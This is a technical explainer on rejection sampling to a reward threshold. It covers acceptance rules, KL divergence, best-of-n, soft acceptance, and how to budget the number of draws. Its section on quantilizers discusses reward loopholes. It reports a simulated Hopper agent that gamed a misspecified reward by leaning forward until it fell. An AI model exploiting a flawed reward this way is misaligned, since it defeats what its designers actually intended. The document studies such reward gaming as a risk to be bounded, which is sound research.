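# Rejection sampling to a reward threshold: how it works, what it costs, and how it compares with fine-tuning

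## What the procedure is and when it is used

Rejection sampling to a reward threshold gets good outputs from a generative model without changing the model. The user draws samples, scores each one, and keeps those that reach a chosen score, continuing until there are enough. The main alternative is to train the model further until good outputs become common, and rejection sampling is the usual baseline for judging whether that training was worthwhile. The method is wasteful because a discarded sample takes as much work to generate and score as a kept one.

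A generative model here is anything that turns randomness into outputs and can be run repeatedly, starting afresh each time. Language models work token by token, a token being a short piece of text or, in biology, an amino acid or a stretch of DNA. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the output. The cycle repeats until the sampler picks an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. Diffusion models start from pure noise. At each step a neural network estimates how much of the current state is noise, and the sampler uses that estimate to draw a slightly cleaner state. After many steps, the result is an image or a molecule. Both kinds of model give a different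 output on nearly every run, which is all that rejection sampling needs from them. The base model is the model before anyone has steered it towards high scores.

The score, called the reward, is one number for each finished sample. It can come from a program, such as one that checks whether a text contains a certain word, or from a physical calculation. For example, *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation* (2025) uses quantum-chemical estimates of the forces on a generated molecule's atoms, or a simpler rule about how many bonds each atom may form. The reward can also come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons of outputs to predict which ones they would prefer.

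The threshold is the lowest reward at which the user keeps a sample. If the reward is pass-or-fail, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the threshold is 1. The model, the reward and the threshold together determine the acceptance rate p, which is the probability that a single sample reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold either lowers p or leaves it unchanged.

### The algorithm

To collect m accepted samples:

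1. Draw one sample from the base model.
2. Compute its reward.
3. Keep the sample if the reward is at or above the threshold, and discard it otherwise.
4. Stop if m samples are in hand. If not, go back to step 1.

Suppose that p = 0.01 and the user wants m = 10 accepted samples. Each accepted sample takes 100 draws on average, so the whole job takes about 1,000 draws, of which 990 are discarded. The total varies between runs, and 700 or 1,400 draws would not be unusual. The loop can end only if the model assigns some probability, however small, to an output that passes. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) state this assumption explicitly for their version of the loop in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

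### Where people use it

The simplest use is generating text that must satisfy a constraint. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, write 30-token passages and accepted only those containing the string "amazing", about one in 435. In a second task, GPT-2, trained further on short stories, had to give a story with a gloomy opening a happy ending. A sentiment scorer graded the last sentence, and a story passed if it scored above 0.98, as one in 200 did. The cut-off turns a graded reward into a yes-or-no test, and the difficulty of the test depends heavily on where the cut-off is set.

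Designers of molecules and DNA face the same situation, but their checks cost more. In *Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators*, Thiel, Cunningham and Barnes (2026) worked with PlasmidGPT, a language model that generates whole plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into bacteria. A plasmid passed their quality control if it had exactly one origin of replication (the site where copying starts), one or two antibiotic-resistance genes, and no exact repeats of 50 base pairs or longer. Of 4,000 sequences from the base model, 4.3% passed, or about one usable design in every 23 draws.

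In mathematics and programming, the check often takes little compute and is unambiguous. A program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the generated code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on long-running coding agents, gives a run a reward of 1 only if the result passes every unit test.

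### Why it is the baseline for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reinforcement-learning form, in which the trainer generates a batch of outputs, scores them, adjusts the weights to make the better outputs more likely, and repeats. If this works, the acceptance rate rises from p to a higher value p', so each accepted sample takes fewer draws.

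Rejection sampling requires only that the user can draw samples and score them. It therefore works on a model behind a commercial interface, whose weights the user cannot access. It also works when the reward has no gradient, meaning no derivative that would indicate how to change a sample, or the model, to raise the score. The method has little to tune, which *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) gives as one possible reason why a closely related method beat reinforcement learning in its tests.

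A high pass rate after fine-tuning is impressive only if it beats the rate that the same effort would have achieved by filtering the old model's outputs. Thiel and colleagues therefore ran rejection-sampling baselines to find out whether reinforcement learning had changed what their model produces or only had the same effect as filtering.

Rejection sampling also guarantees that every kept sample reaches the threshold. A fine-tuned model can still produce samples that fall short because, as Kim and colleagues point out, standard fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to zero. Anyone who needs every output to pass will therefore filter after fine-tuning as well. The fine-tuned model then becomes the proposal, the model that supplies the candidates, and the loop stays the same.

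Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in their tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, that rejection sampling works well mainly when the base model already has a high probability of producing high-reward samples, and can become very inefficient otherwise. How high the probability must be depends on how long each sample takes to generate and score. A 4.3% acceptance rate is a small nuisance if a sample takes a second, but a serious obstacle if scoring one takes a day.

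### KL divergence

Both filtering and fine-tuning move the outputs away from what the base model would have produced, and it helps to have a number for how far. The usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution Q and an old distribution P it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under Q than under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

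Take just two outcomes, pass and fail. The base model passes 1% of the time and a fine-tuned model passes 50% of the time. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.96-0.34=1.61\ \text{nats}.$$

Passes have become 50 times more common, which adds a lot to the divergence, and failures about half as common, which subtracts a little. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and that of the base model from the fine-tuned one is only 0.64 nats. Counting only passes and failures, a source that always passes diverges from the base model by ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats, so going from passing half the time to passing every time adds more divergence than going from 1% to half.

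Fine-tuning methods often include the KL divergence from the base model in their objective. In Uehara and colleagues' version, training maximises the average reward minus a constant times this divergence. Without the penalty, the model may drift too far from what it originally learned.

### Other methods with the same name

John von Neumann described the original method in a 1947 letter to Stanislaw Ulam (Eckhardt, 1987). His paper *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951, reprinted 1961) describes how a machine that produces uniform random numbers can generate numbers that follow another density, f(x). The method requires a scaling factor a such that a·f(x) never exceeds 1. The machine draws two uniform random numbers, X and Y, between 0 and 1. If Y is greater than a·f(X), it rejects the pair and draws again. Otherwise, it accepts X. This amounts to scattering points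 over a square and keeping those under the curve a·f(x). The machine keeps more points where the curve is high, so the accepted values of X follow f. Von Neumann noted that the method's efficiency depends on the ratio of f's average to its maximum, so a curve with one tall spike leads to many rejections.

The same paper has an even simpler example. You can get a fair result from a biased coin if you toss it twice, start over if both tosses agree, and otherwise take the first toss as the answer. Heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads, whatever the bias, so the result is exactly fair. Each accepted answer takes at least four tosses on average.

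Statisticians now use a more general form in which candidates can come from any proposal distribution P. If no candidate is more than M times as probable under the target distribution Q as under P, then accepting each candidate x with probability Q(x)/(M·P(x)) yields samples from Q. Filtering by a threshold is the special case where P is the base model and Q is the base model restricted to passing samples. Each passing sample is then 1/p times as probable under Q as under P, and each failing sample has probability zero under Q. Setting M = 1/p makes the acceptance probability 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the second random number is not needed and comparing the reward with the threshold is enough.

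Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that papers on learning from human feedback usually use "rejection sampling" to mean a different procedure, best-of-n, which draws a fixed number n of samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, or the top few. Nakano and colleagues use the term this way in their work on a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and returned the one that a reward model ranked first. With their largest model, people preferred the best of 64 to a single answer 68% of the time.

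The threshold procedure keeps sampling until a sample passes, whereas best-of-n draws a fixed number of samples and returns the best one even if it falls below the threshold. In the toy case with p = 0.01, the best of 64 samples misses the threshold in about 53% of attempts. When passing samples are plentiful, best-of-n discards most of them. Readers should therefore check the stopping rule of any "rejection-sampling baseline" before comparing figures. Thiel and colleagues, for example, use a fixed number of candidates, at most 64, and count how often at least one passes.

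Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a training method. Lambert gives the steps: generate several completions for each prompt, score them, select the best, and fine-tune the starting model on the selection. In mathematics, the usual rule is to keep completions whose final answer is correct. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023) trained models on their own correct solutions, including different solutions to the same problem. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses a simpler version as a baseline, with one attempt per problem from a standard set of grade-school word problems. This left between 4,000 and 7,000 correct solutions for training, depending on the model.

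The samples can even come from a different model than the one being trained. For *Marathoner*, a large model, Kimi K3, attempted tens of thousands of coding tasks, and the 40,820 runs that passed all their tests became training data for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. This uses the same filter as the four-step algorithm, but it produces a new set of weights, and the new model's own samples can still fail.

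## Choosing the acceptance rule, and what distribution the kept samples follow

Different acceptance rules can produce very different collections of samples from the same base model and reward. A fixed threshold keeps every sample whose reward is high enough. Soft acceptance keeps each sample with a probability that rises with its reward. Best-of-n keeps the highest-reward sample from each batch of n. The distribution of the kept samples has an exact formula for each rule.

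### What a threshold does to the base model

Let a(y) be the probability that the base model produces output y, and let b(y) be 1 if y reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. One turn of the loop produces y and accepts it with probability a(y)b(y). The probability that a turn accepts anything at all is p, the sum of a(y)b(y) over all outputs. Each draw starts afresh, so earlier failures have no effect, and the next kept sample is y with probability

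$$g(y)=\frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{p}.$$

This is the accepted distribution. It is the base model conditioned on reaching the threshold.

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 2 accepts C and D, so p = 0.20, and the kept samples are C with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25. C is three times as likely as D both before and after filtering. The ratio between any two passing outputs stays the same because both probabilities are divided by p.

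Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a true sentence, that people first cultivated potatoes in South America, and a false one, that they did so in Africa. If the base model gives the true sentence 100 times the probability of the false one, and both pass, the true sentence is still 100 times as likely among the kept samples. Rejection sampling preserves relative probabilities only among outputs that pass. If false sentences pass more often than true ones, the kept set will contain a higher proportion of falsehoods than the base model's ordinary output.

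It also follows that scoring further above the threshold doesn't make a sample more likely to be kept. D scores higher than C, but the ratio of D to C is the same after filtering as before. A user who wants a larger share of D has to raise the threshold to 3, which lowers p to 0.05 and leaves only D among the kept samples.

Filtering also preserves repetition, so a molecule generator that produces one stable molecule over and over will still do so after filtering. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified rule for this case that keeps exactly one passing sample per structure. The resulting set is more varied but no longer follows g.

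### How far the accepted distribution lies from the base model

Every passing output is 1/p times as probable under g as under a. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for all of them, so its average is too:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a)=\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

In the four-output example, the divergence is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. For the passages that had to contain "amazing", where one in 435 passed, it is about 6.1 nats. Each halving of the acceptance rate adds 0.69 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula that lets a user estimate the divergence without computing any output's probability. If the first acceptance comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the divergence, ln(1/p), on average.

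No other distribution confined to passing outputs has a smaller divergence from the base model. To see why, let h be any such distribution. On passing outputs a(y) = p·g(y), so

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,a)=\sum_y h(y)\ln\frac{h(y)}{p\,g(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,g)+\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when h equals g. In the example, a source that returned C and D equally often would diverge from the base model by 1.75 nats, and one that always returned C by 1.90, against 1.61 for g. (The result depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of the base model from h is infinite for every h of this kind, because the base model produces failures and h never does.)

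A method can meet the constraint every time and still not sample from the accepted distribution, g. For the "amazing" task, Kim and colleagues tried a shortcut that let the model write 29 tokens and, if the word had not appeared, forced it in as the thirtieth. Every output passes, so no sample is discarded. But the divergence of g from this shortcut was 6.06 nats, almost the same as its divergence from the unfiltered base model. Texts that lead naturally to "amazing" tend to begin differently from average texts, whereas the shortcut adds the word to the end of an average text.

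### Soft acceptance and the exponential tilt

Soft acceptance uses the whole scale of the reward instead of a cut-off. The user keeps a sample with reward r(y) with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right),$$

where r_max is an upper limit on the reward and α sets how strict the rule is. A sample at the limit always survives, and one that falls short by α survives 37% of the time. The kept samples then follow the exponentially tilted distribution

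$$t(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Anil and colleagues restate this as a folklore result. It matters because t is also the distribution that KL-regularised reinforcement learning aims for when α is the weight of the KL penalty. Solving the definition of t for r(y) and substituting into the training objective gives, for any distribution h,

$$\mathbb{E}_h[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,a)=\alpha\ln Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,t).$$

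Only the last term depends on h, and it is zero when h = t, so t is the unique optimum. Someone with enough compute to generate and discard the rejected samples can therefore sample exactly from the distribution that a training run would only approximate.

With α = 1, soft acceptance on the four-output model returns A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.15, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.29. The average reward is 1.76 and the divergence is 0.53 nats, so the KL-regularised training objective is 1.23. The threshold rule at 2 has a higher average reward, 2.25, but its divergence of 1.61 nats reduces the objective to 0.64, which is lower than the unfiltered base model's 0.75. The threshold rule still suits a user who needs every sample to reach a reward of 2, because 38% of the softly accepted samples fall short.

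A stricter α of about 0.51 makes the comparison fairer, because the tilted distribution is then the same distance from the base model as the threshold distribution. Its average reward is 2.52, compared with 2.25 for the threshold distribution. But about 9% of its samples still miss the threshold, and each kept sample takes 12.7 draws on average instead of 5.

The usual objection to soft acceptance is the number of draws it needs. Anil and colleagues observe that α is often small in practice, which makes acceptance rare. If the user sets the upper limit r_max too high by an amount d, the distribution stays correct but the acceptance rate falls by a factor of e^(d/α). Setting the limit at 5 instead of 3 in the example, with α = 1, multiplies the number of draws by 7.4. If the limit is too low, the formula gives probabilities above 1 for the best samples, and capping those at 1 makes the best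 samples rarer than they should be.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the two rules give nearly the same distribution when α is small. The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, e^(1/α), before normalising. If the base model passes 1% of the time and α = 0.1, the tilted distribution passes 99.6% of the time, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the accepted distribution, g. Training with a pass-or-fail reward and a weak KL penalty therefore moves the model towards g, although it may not get there. Anil and colleagues prove a more general version: the samples kept under any acceptance rule in a broad class follow the distribution that is optimal for KL-regularised training when the reward is α times the logarithm of the acceptance probability.

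### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has a fixed cost. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs share a reward, the probability that the procedure returns y is

$$F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

In the example with n = 5, the probability of returning D is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, and the probability of returning A is 0.5⁵ = 0.03. The threshold rule also takes five draws on average here.

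| | Base model | Threshold 2 | Soft, α = 1 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| D (reward 3) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| Samples below 2 | 80% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| KL from base model (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Draws per kept sample | 1 | 5 on average | 5.9 on average | 5 always |

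For the same average number of draws, the threshold rule gives a higher reward than best-of-n but moves further from the base model. In a third of the batches, no output reaches a reward of 2, so best-of-n returns an output that scores below 2.

Papers on language models have long used the formula ln n − (n−1)/n for the divergence of best-of-n from the base model. If rewards never tie and each output has a tiny probability, a draw's percentile rank u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

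Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the value for always returning the better output, however large n is. But the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to draw the same output twice within the batch, as with long texts, but not when there are few plausible answers. The researchers found it loose at an n of about 20 when they gave a version of Google's Gemma model the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

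The formula also overestimates the divergence when rewards are pass-or-fail, even if every text is different, because so many outputs tie. With p = 0.01, n = 64 and ties broken at random, the true divergence is 1.50 nats, less than half the formula's value. Published curves that plot reward against this formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n is from the base model and understate how well it does at a given divergence.

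The other standard measure is the win rate, the probability that a method's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-n, the win rate is at most n/(n+1) if the same reward is used to select and compare outputs. The method takes n draws from the base model, and the comparison adds one more. Without ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the method loses one time in n + 1. Ties can only lower its win rate. For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%, far above the 68% that WebGPT's best-of-64 answers achieved with human judges.

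For a threshold, Beirami and colleagues derive a win rate of 1 − p/2, where p is the probability that a sample reaches the threshold. A threshold that one sample in 100 reaches takes the same average number of draws as best-of-100. It wins more often (99.5% versus 99.0%) but diverges further from the base model (4.61 nats versus 3.62). Loosening the threshold until the divergences match lowers its win rate to 98.7%. The researchers conclude that the threshold rule raises reward more effectively on a given compute budget, while best-of-n offers a better trade-off between reward and divergence. They leave open how to combine the two.

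### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum of KL-regularised training

Best-of-n often matches or beats reinforcement learning when researchers plot reward against divergence. Two groups explained this in 2024, in different ways.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-n is essentially the KL-regularised optimum for a different reward that ranks all outputs in the same order as the original. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ derived above has this form, since it is proportional to e^((n−1)·ln u), an exponential tilt with α = 1/(n−1) and reward ln u, the logarithm of the percentile rank.

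They also show that this choice of reward gives essentially the best possible win rate for its divergence. When there are no ties, a method's win rate is the average rank u of its outputs, so the true optimum is the tilt with u as the reward. At n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time, and the optimum at the same divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 100, the two agree to five decimal places. The argument assumes that each output is very improbable, which is reasonable for paragraphs but not for one-word answers.

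Win rate depends only on how the reward ranks responses. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) asked whether best-of-n also comes close to the tilted distribution for the original reward. They first proved that if a method stays within the same divergence budget as the tilted distribution and its average reward is within ε of it, the method can diverge from the tilted distribution by at most ε/α. They then showed that best-of-n earns nearly the same reward if the model draws each of its m tokens independently from one fixed distribution and the reward is a sum of scores for the individual tokens. Under these conditions, if n = e^(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as the text gets longer.

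The proof uses the fact that only the mix of tokens in a text matters in this setting. A batch of e^(mδ) texts will contain mixes with probabilities down to about e^(−mδ) and hardly any rarer ones. Picking the best text in the batch is therefore much like picking the best mix within a fixed divergence of the normal one, which is the problem the tilted distribution solves.

Neither assumption holds for a real language model, and the theorem's n quickly becomes impractically large as the text gets longer. Even at 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text requires about 22,000 draws, and a 200-token text requires nearly 500 million. The result also applies to divergence per token, so the total divergence for a whole text may still grow with length.

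Yang and colleagues' numerical checks are more encouraging for everyday use. With randomly chosen distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the two methods diverged by at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats, which is not negligible. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a formula for the α that corresponds to a given n. This α falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of ln n, so selection becomes stricter only very slowly as n increases.

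In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) have since dropped the assumption that tokens are independent. They model text as a Markov chain, so each token can depend on a fixed number of preceding ones, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text. The per-token divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution still goes to zero, with the same exponential growth in n. A penalty for repeated phrases is a reward of this kind, but a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem is not, because a sum of local scores cannot determine whether the answer is right.

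They also showed that, for outputs of a single token, the best-of-n distribution and the regularised optimum are identical only when rewards have a highest value and the amounts by which samples fall short of it follow an exponential distribution with mean (n−1)α. Actual rewards may not meet these conditions. Best-of-n is therefore a good stand-in for the regularised optimum when ranking matters, but a less certain one when the size of the reward matters.

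### Quantilizers and a limit on harm

All of this assumes that the reward is accurate. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is an acceptance rule for a designer who suspects that the reward leaves something out. The designer picks a base distribution of actions, for instance one weighted by how likely a person would be to take each action. The system sorts the actions by expected utility, its estimate of how good they are, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

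If the base distribution is a generative model and the utility is the reward, a q-quantilizer is rejection sampling with the threshold set by rank, at the reward that a fraction q of samples reach. The two differ only when the top fraction q includes just part of one output's probability. On the four-output model, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps every draw of D, which has probability 0.05, and a third of the draws of C, which supply the other 0.05. It then returns C and D equally often.

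The guarantee takes one line to prove. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key step, which is that no action is more than 1/q times as probable under the quantilizer Q as under the base distribution. Let c(y) be a hidden harm that the reward does not measure, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y\frac{a(y)}{q}\,c(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_a[c]}{q}.$$

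Sampling from the top 10% can raise expected harm at most tenfold, and sampling from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. The worst case occurs when all the harmful outputs are in the top fraction, as they might be if the reward had a loophole. We can apply the bound without knowing where the loophole is.

The other acceptance rules have a similar limit. The kept sample is one of the draws, so its harm cannot exceed the combined harm of all the draws made to get it. Expected harm per kept sample is therefore at most the base model's expected harm times the average number of draws, which is n for best-of-n and 5.9 for soft acceptance in the table above.

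Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any distribution that makes no output more than 1/q times as probable as the base model does. The way to get the most reward under such a cap is to raise the best output to its cap, then the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. A limit on the largest increase in any output's probability leads to the threshold, and a limit on the average log-increase, which is the KL divergence, leads to the tilt. At an equal divergence of 1.61 nats, the tilt makes D 12.7 times as probable as the base model does, and the threshold makes it 5 times as probable, so the tilt is the worse choice if D turns out to be the loophole.

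The bound also gives a way to set the threshold. The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains that a smaller q raises the measured reward but also raises the possible hidden loss in proportion to 1/q. Suppose hidden harm from the example's base model averages 0.1 units of reward per sample. The guaranteed net reward is then 0.65 with no filtering, 1.30 for the top half, 1.75 for the top fifth and 1.00 for the top twentieth, so the threshold of 2, which keeps the top fifth, is the best of these. If the hidden harm averages 0.3 instead, the top half is best.

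Carey shows that the case for quantilizing assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can be arbitrarily good but only boundedly bad, either imitating the base distribution or maximising has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If they can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI's summary adds that everything depends on the choice of base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty with repetition is that the increases in probability multiply. Filtering each of ten successive steps to its top tenth can make a whole sequence up to ten billion times as probable as it was under the base distribution.

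Carey's experiments tested quantilizers in three simulated control tasks where the reward given to the agents differed from the true score, with mixed results. In Hopper, the given reward was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true scores than the reward-maximising agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human play, they did substantially better only in Hopper, and there only at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top fraction of recorded games, which is closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than to rejection sampling. Such a network only approximates the top fraction, so the 1/q bound, which applies when the base model's samples are filtered directly, does not strictly apply to it.

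### Which rule to use

A threshold suits requirements with a natural cut-off, such as passing a unit test or designing a plasmid with exactly one origin of replication. It also suits cases where the kept samples must represent the base model's successful outputs, because only the threshold's distribution, g, preserves the relative frequencies of those outputs. With a threshold, the user must be able to tolerate an unpredictable running time.

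Best-of-n suits a service that must return one answer per request after a fixed delay, and it can draw all its samples in parallel. It uses only the order of the rewards, which helps with reward models trained on comparisons. Their scores may be higher on some prompts than on others, so a single cut-off could be trivial to reach on one prompt and unreachable on another. A threshold set by rank, as in a quantilizer, also avoids this problem, and it lets a user who distrusts the reward decide in advance how much extra harm to risk.

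Soft acceptance is mainly useful as a reference for what KL-regularised training would produce if it worked perfectly. To use it this way, α must be large enough to keep the number of draws manageable, and the user must know a valid upper bound on the reward.

A common compromise is to draw at most n samples and return nothing if none passes. Returning the first sample that passes gives an exact sample from g whenever there is an answer. Returning the highest-scoring sample that passes also meets the threshold, but it shifts the results towards higher rewards, with a distribution somewhere between those of the two rules.

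When filtering across many prompts, it is better to count accepted samples separately for each prompt. If one prompt has an acceptance rate of 50% and another 1%, and both get the same number of draws, about 98% of the kept samples will answer the easy prompt. Collecting a fixed number of accepted samples for each prompt keeps the balance, but most of the draws will then go to the hard one.

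## Estimating the acceptance rate and budgeting the run

The compute needed for rejection sampling depends mostly on the acceptance rate p, which the user rarely knows in advance. The user can estimate p with a short pilot run and use the estimate to budget the full run. The pilot may also show that the threshold is too high to reach.

### The pilot run

In a pilot, the user draws N samples from the base model, scores them all and counts the passes, k. The estimate of the acceptance rate p is k/N. When p is small, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√k, so its precision depends almost entirely on the number of passes, not the number of draws. Ten passes give p to within about 30%, and a hundred to within about 10%.

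The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the count to give a range for p. Its lower end is the p at which a pilot would produce k or more passes only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the p at which a pilot would produce k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The range contains the true p in at least 95% of pilots. For the plasmid generator, where about 172 of 4,000 sequences passed, it runs from 3.7% to 5.0%, or 20 to 27 draws per accepted sample. The estimate is much less certain when passes are rarer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that even 10,000 draws give an unreliable estimate when p is about 0.001. Ten passes in 10,000 draws are compatible with any p from 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the average number of draws per accepted sample could be anywhere from 540 to 2,100.

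A run with no passes still gives an upper limit on the acceptance rate p. The probability of N failures in a row is (1−p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. By this "rule of three", 1,000 draws without a pass imply that p is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. An accepted sample would then take at least about 330 draws on average, but the run sets no upper limit on that number.

The user can also fix the number of passes instead of the number of draws, and stop the pilot at the m-th pass. If that happens on draw N, the unbiased estimate of p is

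$$\hat p=\frac{m-1}{N-1}.$$

Sampling always stops on a pass, so the last draw carries no information about how often passes occur, and the formula leaves it out. If the tenth pass comes on draw 800, the estimate is 9/799 ≈ 0.0113, whereas the plain ratio, 10/800, gives 0.0125. The plain ratio overestimates p by about 11% on average with ten passes, but by far more with one. If p is 0.01, stopping at the first pass and reporting 1/N gives 0.047 on average. For the number of draws per accepted sample, N/m is an unbiased estimate of 1/p.

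Stopping at the m-th pass fixes the relative precision in advance, at roughly 1/√m, but the pilot could run for a long time. A sensible compromise is to stop after ten passes or at the largest number of draws the user's budget allows, whichever comes first.

The pilot's accepted samples count towards the final total, because they come from the same model under the same rule. Storing every reward, not just the pass or fail, is also useful because one pilot can then give an acceptance rate for any threshold that enough of its samples reach.

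### From the acceptance rate to a budget

Let T be the number of draws up to and including the first pass. The first draw passes with probability p. Otherwise the loop starts again, having used one draw, so the mean satisfies E[T] = 1 + (1−p)E[T], and E[T] = 1/p. The same argument applied to T² gives a variance of (1−p)/p². Collecting m accepted samples repeats this wait m times independently, so the means and variances add up:

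$$\text{mean draws}=\frac{m}{p},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{m(1-p)}{p^2},\qquad \text{mean discards}=\frac{m(1-p)}{p}.$$

The total number of draws needed to collect m accepted samples follows the negative binomial distribution. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is about 1/√m, so the total is more predictable, in relative terms, when m is large.

If the acceptance rate p is 0.01, getting one accepted sample takes 100 draws on average, but a budget of 100 draws yields none 37% of the time. Half of all runs finish within 69 draws, and a few very long ones raise the mean to 100. To be 95% sure of an accepted sample, the user needs a budget of 299 draws, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. For 99% certainty, the user needs 459.

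| Accepted samples wanted | Mean draws | Standard deviation | Draws for 95% certainty | Ratio to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 299 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 315 | 1,570 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 995 | 11,700 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,150 | 105,000 | 1.05 |

The table assumes that p is known. When many accepted samples are needed, error in the pilot estimate matters more than random variation during the run. Suppose ten samples passed in a pilot of 1,000, and the user wants 1,000 accepted samples. If p were exactly 0.01, the total would stay within a few per cent of 100,000 draws. But the pilot's interval for p runs from 0.0048 to 0.018, so the expected number of draws could be anywhere between 55,000 and 208,000. Updating the estimate as passes accumulate is therefore better than relying on the pilot throughout.

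The draws are independent, so at p = 0.01 the expected wait is still 100 more draws even after 200 failures. A long run of failures is a reason to stop only because it suggests that p is lower than the user thought.

### How the cost grows with the threshold

When the reward follows a normal distribution, the number of draws needed per accepted sample rises quickly with the threshold. It averages 44 for a threshold two standard deviations above the mean, 741 for three, and 31,600 for four. This number grows roughly as e^(z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean, so each equal increase in z multiplies it by more than the last. Raising the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 27% to the number of draws at z = 2, 40% at z = 3 and 53% at z = 4.

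The same relationship limits how far extra compute can raise the threshold. With 741 draws per accepted sample, a user can set the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. Ten times as many draws would raise it only to about 3.6.

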